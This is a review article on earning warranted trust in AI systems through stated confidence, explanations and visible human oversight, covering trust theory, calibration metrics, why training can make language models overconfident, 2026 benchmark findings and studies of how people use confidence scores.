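# Stated confidence, explanations and visible human oversight as ways to earn warranted trust in AI

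## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be warranted?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read medical images, score loan applications, price used cars and identify vehicles in surveillance footage. These systems make mistakes, and people often cannot tell from an output alone whether it is wrong. Developers, designers and lawmakers have proposed three measures to help people trust such systems as much as the systems deserve and no more. A system can state how confident it is in an output, it can explain how it reached the output, and the organisation that runs it can show people that a human oversees it. Whether these measures work depends on what it means for a system to deserve trust, and researchers have been refining an answer to that question for more than two decades.

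### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, gives a much-used definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, which may be a machine, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a diagnosis. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, its capacity to do what the person needs.

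Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who has a low opinion of a system may have to rely on it anyway. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), and self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what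 people do.

A mismatch between trust and trustworthiness can be dangerous. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the automation can do overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which leads to disuse.

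On this view, good trust matches a system's capability, and Lee and See divide that match into three parts. The first is calibration, which means that the level of trust is right. (Work on AI more often uses the word to describe a system's stated confidence.) The second is resolution, which means that trust changes when capability changes. A person who trusts a mediocre system and an excellent one almost equally has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of them. The third is specificity, which means that trust applies to particular functions and moments. A driver might reasonably trust a navigation app on motorways and doubt it in a city full of roadworks.

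Making trust warranted does not necessarily mean trusting less. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

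### Trust that the system has caused

Trust in an AI system can match the system's accuracy by accident. Suppose doctors at a hospital are impressed by a diagnostic tool's attractive interface, and happen to trust the tool about as much as its accuracy merits. If an update then makes the tool less accurate but leaves the interface unchanged, the doctors will trust it as much as before, because their trust was based on the interface.

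Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) propose in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. For example, an expensive project tends to produce both a polished interface and a good model. Trust based on the polish is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and the trust never harms anyone, because the polish does not make the predictions right. Distrust is likewise warranted if it stems from a real incapacity of the system. Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust useful because it lets people get some benefit from an imperfect system.

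Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how good it really is, and measuring trust again. They can make the system worse by handicapping it or better by replacing it with an oracle. The more trust changes with the system's quality, the more of it is warranted. The test is difficult to run, and Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for it are underdeveloped. Asking people whether their trust is appropriate is easier but is not a substitute. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that directly assessing whether trust matches a system's performance requires independent evidence of that performance, and that a study without it can record only people's opinions of their own judgement.

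Whether trust is warranted also depends on what a person trusts the system to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. A model might fulfil a contract to predict accurately but break one to protect privacy. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation then reveals a pattern in its errors. For example, a credit-scoring model might do well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. A loan officer who knows this can tell which scores to trust, even though the model's accuracy has not changed. Trust in correctness therefore depends less on the overall success rate than on having information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can provide that information, and they add in a note that well-calibrated probabilities can too.

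Later work challenges this account in two ways. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* focuses on how a person comes to trust a system rather than on the trust itself. It argues that a degree of belief in a system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it results from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to get such beliefs right. An ordinary user, who will never run a manipulation experiment, can aim to follow such a process. *Between map and maze*, a review of work on trust in healthcare AI, is more sceptical. It found talk of overtrust and undertrust in 11 of 82 publications and objects that such talk implies a universal standard for how much trust is right. The idea of a contract answers part of this objection, because it ties the standard to a stated task. But it leaves open how many errors are tolerable and who should decide, and a lender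 and a borrower may well disagree about that.

### Four outcomes, and one hundred cases

For someone who acts on an AI system's outputs, the practical side of warranted trust is appropriate reliance. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) warn that the literature does not define this term well, but they give the common definition, which is that people should agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one is therefore appropriate. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

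Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases. A careful user accepts all 80 correct outputs, rejects 15 of the 20 errors, and finds the right answer in 10 of those 15 cases. The user is then right in 90 cases, which is better than the AI alone. If a cue such as a reassuring badge persuades the user to accept everything, acceptance rises from 85 outputs to 100, and the user would probably report more trust in a survey, but the number of right answers falls to 80.

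For comparison, the table below includes a third user, who also accepts 85 outputs but picks them at random. This user does as well as the careful user on the remaining 15.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance) | Wrong outputs rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 90 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
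| Accepts 85 at random | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 78 |

The careful user and the random user accept outputs equally often but end 12 points apart, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether reliance is appropriate. A persuasive cue can look like a success because it would raise the random user's score from 78 to 80, even though it would lower the careful user's score by 10 points. Where people overrule a good system badly, making them more compliant improves results, but it can't raise anyone's score above the AI's own 80. Users can exceed that only by telling right outputs from wrong ones.

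*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a conflict did not change their behavior. Written explanations raised accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to participants again following the advice more, which helped because the AI was usually right.

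Researchers disagree about which cases should count as reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. It counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping a right answer against wrong advice is correct self-reliance. The scheme excludes cases where the first answer and the advice agreed, because nobody can tell reliance from coincidence there. If the careful user would have answered 60 of the 80 right cases correctly without help, only the other 20 would count as reliance on the AI.

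Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simpler scheme, ten used the stricter one and two used another, so experiments on "appropriate reliance" do not all measure the same thing. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers. This matters because, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, trust exists only where a person has something to lose, and a crowd worker labelling images risks very little.

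### What each measure should do

The argument for the three measures is that each gives careful users information they need. Google's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of guidance for designers, expresses the hope that good explanations will let users know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement.

Stated confidence should help users decide when to rely on an AI system. In Google's example, an app identifies a plant as poison oak with 80% confidence. If such figures are accurate, a hiker who knows no botany can treat a 99% identification differently from a 55% one. But Google's designers warn that a misleadingly high figure may lead people to accept a result blindly.

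An explanation should let the user check the model's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to a doctor citing respectable studies to support a diagnosis. They say an explanation gives grounds for trust only if the user understands how the model actually reasoned and that reasoning fits what the user already believes good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson facing an expert task may have no such beliefs, and then even a perfectly clear explanation gives no grounds for trust.

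Unlike stated confidence and explanations, human oversight leaves the checking to somebody else. Telling people that a human reviews the outputs amounts to a promise that someone will catch the errors. This is what Jacovi and colleagues call trust by proxy, in which people who cannot assess the AI themselves rely on an expert's opinion of it. It solves only part of the problem, because people must now decide whether to trust the expert, which means judging a person and an institution.

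Some researchers expect stated confidence and explanations to work best together. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) argue that a person working with an AI system needs a correct mental model of what it can and cannot do. Explanations show what the system has learned, and uncertainty estimates show the limits of that learning. The paper gives the example of a military analyst whose software identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. For one vehicle, the explanation shows that the software based its answer on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and concludes that the answer may be wrong. A second vehicle has a new pattern that was absent from the training data. The software reports high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge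 and could be reduced with more data, so the analyst knows not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst, because the software's internal representation of an image so unlike its training data means little.

Tomsett and colleagues call the scenario somewhat contrived, and their argument is not based on an experiment. It also assumes that the explanation shows what really drove the classification, that the software recognises the second image as unfamiliar, and that the analyst knows about camouflage and has time to think. An analyst who doesn't know about camouflage may only be reassured by the first explanation.

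### How people read the signs

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) examines whether people will reason like the analyst. It starts from the observation that people judge trustworthiness through cues, because they can't perceive it directly. A cue is any information in a system that can contribute to a judgement of trust, such as an accuracy figure, a certificate, a doctor's rating or a sleek design. Drawing on research into how people judge websites, Liao and Sundar describe two ways of handling cues. People with the ability and motivation can examine the content. Everyone else, and anyone who is tired or rushed, relies on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a system is sound because an authority approved it or capable because it can explain itself.

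Rules of thumb are not always bad, and Liao and Sundar want designers to distinguish misleading cues from the rest. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions. Its creator must use it truthfully. It must reflect something that bears on the system's trustworthiness, such as its ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process. And it must lead its intended audience to trust the system about as much as the system merits. Because of the last condition, a cue's quality depends partly on its audience. In their hypothetical example, an app called HealthChecker suggests diagnoses from symptoms. Its explanations are likely to serve a doctor well, because she can compare the listed symptoms with her own knowledge. The same explanations may lead a patient to trust the app too much, because he may notice only that the app gives reasons.

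Liao and Sundar's second concept deals with lying. They recommend "expensive" cues, which take a creator real money, time or effort to present believably. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a signal is more reliable if a weak animal lacks the resources to fake it. They rank an audit trail or an outside certificate as more expensive than a static accuracy figure. They acknowledge that preferring expensive cues favours large companies.

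The idea gives mixed results when applied to stated confidence, explanations and visible human oversight. Most models can produce a confidence score with little extra work. An explanation takes some design work, but a persuasive one need not take more than an accurate one. Human oversight takes effort because someone has to review the decisions, but claiming that a human checks every decision takes almost none. HealthChecker sends its suggestions to the patient's own doctor for verification, and Liao and Sundar judge that patients will be well served by trusting the doctor's ratings. That holds if the doctor reads each suggestion carefully and catches the bad ones, which the case study cannot test.

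### Two audiences, two tests

The user of an AI system, such as a doctor who consults it for a second opinion, is in a different position from a person affected by the resulting decision, such as her patient. Jacovi and colleagues describe a loan officer who uses an AI credit score. The officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal or higher interest rate. The officer can accept or reject the score, but the applicant usually cannot, so appropriate reliance, as defined above, does not apply to the applicant. Applicants can accept the decision, contest it or take their business elsewhere, often with less information than the officer has. Some people are both user and affected person, such as a patient who consults a symptom checker alone at home.

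The same measure can therefore succeed with one audience and fail with the other. A confidence score may help the officer but never reach the applicant. Learning that a human took part in the decision may matter a great deal to the applicant, but the officer already knows this, being the human involved.

For either audience, a measure has to pass two tests. First, the signal must be accurate. About eight in ten outputs given with 80% confidence should be right, an explanation should report what actually produced the output, and an overseer should be able to catch errors and do so in practice. Second, people must respond to the signal well. Users should accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones, and affected people should trust a sound process and doubt or challenge an unsound one. A measure can pass either test and fail the other. People may ignore an accurate confidence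 figure, and a false assurance of human review may comfort them as much as a true one.

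## Can an AI system state accurately how confident it is?

Most recent research on whether stated confidence is accurate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their stated confidence tends to be too high, especially on hard tasks, but it often still separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The size of the error depends on the model, the task and the method used to obtain the confidence estimate.

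### Four ways to get a figure from a language model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token that could come next. One way to get a confidence figure is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Long answers then score low merely because they contain more tokens, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

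Measuring a model's confidence from its internal probabilities requires access to those probabilities. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often withhold them from users of commercial models. The method also measures how likely the model is to write particular words, which isn't the same as the chance that the words are true. A model that is sure of a fact but could phrase it in five ways will spread its probability over all five. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that such scores depend on how researchers combine the probabilities of individual tokens, and that an answer's wording and length can distort them.

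The text before an answer also affects the probability a model assigns to it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five models on four sets of questions, then recalculated the token probability of each same answer after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, although the answers were no more or less accurate. For models that reason in writing before they answer, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of C as the final answer is heavily biased.

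A second method, known as P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The researcher then reads off the probabilities that the next token is "True" ($p_T$) or "False" ($p_F$), and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}$$

P(True) also needs the internal probabilities, and it relies on the model to catch its own mistakes. Whether this works depends on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with the average likelihood of the answer on a set of science questions. P(True) reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.134 to 0.080 for the small model Phi-2, but increased it from 0.119 to 0.275 for another, Qwen-1.5B.

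Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten samples match the answer being evaluated, that answer gets a confidence of 70%. This method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one. Someone also has to decide when two answers count as the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers produce a confidence of 100%.

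The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and almost any question. In *Confidence Bench*, the prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip. Some versions ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, because a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers (*Probability is Not Enough*, 2026).

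A model's stated confidence is generated text, and it can be crude. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate and found that stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A bad figure may mean that the model has no usable information about its own reliability, or that it has the information but fails to express it.

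Studies disagree about which method is best. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested multiple-choice questions in several languages. Token probabilities came closest to actual accuracy, followed by agreement among samples and verbal hedges such as "probably", and stated numbers did worst. Michael and colleagues found that stated numbers did slightly better than token probabilities on the three models where they could compare the two. Differences in prompts may explain some of this disagreement. In 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt while keeping the answer fixed reversed which of these two methods was better calibrated.

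Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that users see only the text, so they depend on the numbers and hedges in it even where the model's hidden probabilities are more accurate.

### How to measure the match

Researchers test confidence figures by grading the answers and comparing the figures with the grades. Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N$ be the number of answers.

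Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example from 80% to 90%. For each bin $m$, which holds $n_m$ answers, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then averages the gaps across bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect, and 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The score depends somewhat on how researchers choose the bins, and it doesn't show whether the confidence was too high or too low.

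The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The main attraction of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. The term $q(1-q)$ reflects how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on $p$.

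AUC (short for "area under the curve", and often written AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

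Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Confidence is 0.20 too high in the first group and matches accuracy in the second, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.245. AUC compares each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and the two tie in 4,500. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is (2,800 + 2,250) / 9,100, or about 0.555.

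Two changes to this system show why one measure isn't enough. A developer could relabel every 90% as 70%, or the system could state 65% every time, since it is right in 130 of 200 cases.

| What the system states | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 65% every time | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

Always stating 65% gives perfect calibration and improves the Brier score, but the figure no longer helps users decide which answers to check. A user with time to check half the answers would find 40 of the 70 errors by checking the less confident group. With a constant 65%, the user would have to pick at random and would find about 35. The relabelled system is also perfectly calibrated, and its user would still find 40. Relabelling requires only a record of past results, whereas better discrimination requires new information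 about which answers are wrong.

### Why training can make a model overconfident

A language model first learns to predict text, and this training rewards it for giving each continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe models at this stage as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as evidence that this later training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. To explain this, Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters like answers that sound sure, training on their preferences teaches the model to sound sure.

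Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer scores the same at 99% confidence as at 30%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through this kind of training and tested it on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on wrong answers.

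Later training doesn't always harm calibration, however. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction training consistently improved the calibration of confidence expressed in words and numbers, although it worsened the calibration of internal signals.

The most direct fix is to include confidence in the reward. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had a model state its confidence twice, once after reading a problem and again after reasoning and answering. During training, the model attempted each problem several times. The researchers scored the early figure against the share of attempts that succeeded and the later figure against the result of that attempt. Both rewards were $1-(p-t)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $t$ is the target, so they give the model the same incentive to be honest as the Brier score does. They also kept a reward for correct answers, because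 a model could otherwise get a high reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

They tested the method on mathematics problems like those used in training. For a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rewarding only correctness gave an ECE of 0.211 and an AUC of 0.502. The new method gave an ECE of 0.028 and an AUC of 0.806, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.0%. A 30-billion-parameter model improved about as much. A rival method on the larger model achieved an ECE of 0.023 but an AUC of only 0.508, much like the hypothetical system that always states 65%.

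The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. The smaller model answered only about 5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, and its ECE on them was 0.296. That is much better than the 0.789 from rewarding correctness alone, but still too high for a user to accept the model's stated confidence as accurate.

Another approach penalises wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and abstaining earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that reward schemes built on this idea can encourage both accuracy and honest confidence. It also shows that other schemes favour overconfidence or underconfidence, and that models trained on them tend to develop the same bias.

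*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues against training a model using the confidence numbers it writes as text, because in practice the model ends up using only a handful of values. It proposes reading confidence directly from the model instead.

### What tests in 2026 found

*Confidence Bench* tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Newer models have since overtaken all 15. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

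ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This comparison is harsher than it looks. A random guesser scores well because its failures are easy to predict. A fairer benchmark is a model that always states its own average accuracy, $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time, so the benchmark for it is about 0.220, and its actual score of 0.191 was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213 against a benchmark of 0.212, so its varying figures were worth no more than a constant. Flash-Lite did far worse than its benchmark of 0.247. For Claude Opus 4.6 the benchmark is 0.182, and its 0.103 shows that its confidence carried a good deal of information.

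Calibration was much worse in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. The researchers later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the statement was faulty. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (a rate of 0.103). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% every time.

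The forecasts still had some value as a ranking, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the forecasts to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose estimates were too high. The results also can't be used to judge forecasts below 50%.

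*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task. The audit gave one leading model from each of six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model answered the questions three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder.

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right, so the confidence scores were almost no help to a user trying to find the errors. Other models did better. When given the full folder, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was right in 93% of the 76 answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, and in none of the ten where it stated less than 60%.

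With the full folder, the six models together stated a confidence of 80% or more in 72% of their wrong answers. But the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and a provisional regrading lowered the share to about 50%. The exact figure is uncertain, and the audit was small and done by one author at a company, but confident errors were common under both gradings.

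*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, so the task was likely to mislead anyone who associates formal writing with older writers. DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing, but stated an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, matching 94% correctly with an average stated confidence of 67%.

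Lee then tested whether each model was more confident when it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was, and only slightly (r = 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Sending low-confidence answers to a human for checking would have been counterproductive with those three. Because this case study used only three texts, chosen to contradict a common stereotype, it shows that stated confidence can become useless or misleading on a particular task, but not how often that happens.

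### Why results differ between tasks and models

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends in large part on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publicly committing to their analysis. Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easier science questions.

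The researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by giving models a person's sex and current age and asking them to guess the age at death. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, and the researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. On average, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It fits the result on open conjectures, an extremely hard task on which the models were extremely overconfident.

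Stated confidence tracks difficulty more closely in some models than in others. In the age-at-death test, the average correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further improvement at the high setting. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

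Part of that advantage may reflect accuracy. Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30, even though they assign confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found this effect in real comparisons between models. To remove it, they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted the answers so that accuracy matched. The model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse. This correction matters when asking whether larger models are better at judging their own answers, but a user who only wants to know how far to trust a stated 90% still needs the uncorrected error.

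A model's calibration can also vary with the user's language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and in African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two methods were about equal. Terranova and colleagues also found better calibration in English than in the other languages they studied. Testing a model in English may therefore reveal little about how far someone using another language can trust its stated confidence.

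Because calibration varies so much, users need calibration results for their own model on tasks like theirs, but developers rarely publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration.

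## Do people rely on AI more wisely when it states its confidence?

When an AI system states its confidence, people change how much they believe it and how often they follow it, but there is much less evidence that they make better decisions. One reason is that the confidence figures are often wrong. Accurate figures have also failed to help, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful may not have a better one.

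### Why an accurate score may not help

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test of accurate confidence scores. They asked 72 people recruited online to guess whether a person in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants guessed, then either kept their answer or adopted a machine-learning model's prediction. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's record.

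Participants who saw no confidence scores adopted the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was very high or close to chance. Those who saw scores adopted it clearly more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to adopt it before seeing its prediction. Their trust tracked the model's reliability, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no scores.

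The likely explanation is that participants and the model found the same cases hard. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When it was very confident, most participants had already given the same answer, so there were few mistakes to correct. When it was unsure, participants did no better by relying on their own judgement.

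Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, and both figures are accurate. It gets 45 + 30 = 75 right. A user accepts the 90% answers and decides the other 50 cases alone. If the user is right in 55% of those cases, the expected total is 72.5, which is worse than following the system every time. If the user knows something the system doesn't and is right in 70% of them, the total is 80.

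More generally, let $a(c)$ be the system's accuracy at confidence $c$, $h(c)$ the user's own accuracy on the same cases, and $s(c)$ the share of cases at that level. A user who goes with whichever is better at each level beats the system alone by

$$\text{gain} = \sum_c s(c)\,\max\bigl(0,\ h(c)-a(c)\bigr)$$

The gain is zero if the user does no better than the system at any level of confidence. The formula assumes that the user can only choose between two existing answers, but a user who can look things up can also check the doubtful ones.

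Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the model and telling them it had been withheld. But the model's accuracy on a test set fell only from 84% to 83%, so knowing marital status gave participants little advantage.

They also tested explanations, with nine further participants. A bar chart showed how strongly each fact pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. Participants adopted the model's answer about as often as people who saw no chart, and their accuracy did not improve. This was true even when the model was unsure, which people should in theory have been able to tell from the lack of strong bars. With only nine participants, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

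### How sure a chatbot sounds

Chatbots usually answer in prose without a confidence score, so people have to judge from the writing how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

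In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The researchers used AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to compare how well people's estimates and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
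| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (a small version), short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' explanations therefore left out useful information that their internal signals contained. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the two models got only 55% and 50% of these questions right. People used to a chatbot that is usually right may have expected higher accuracy.

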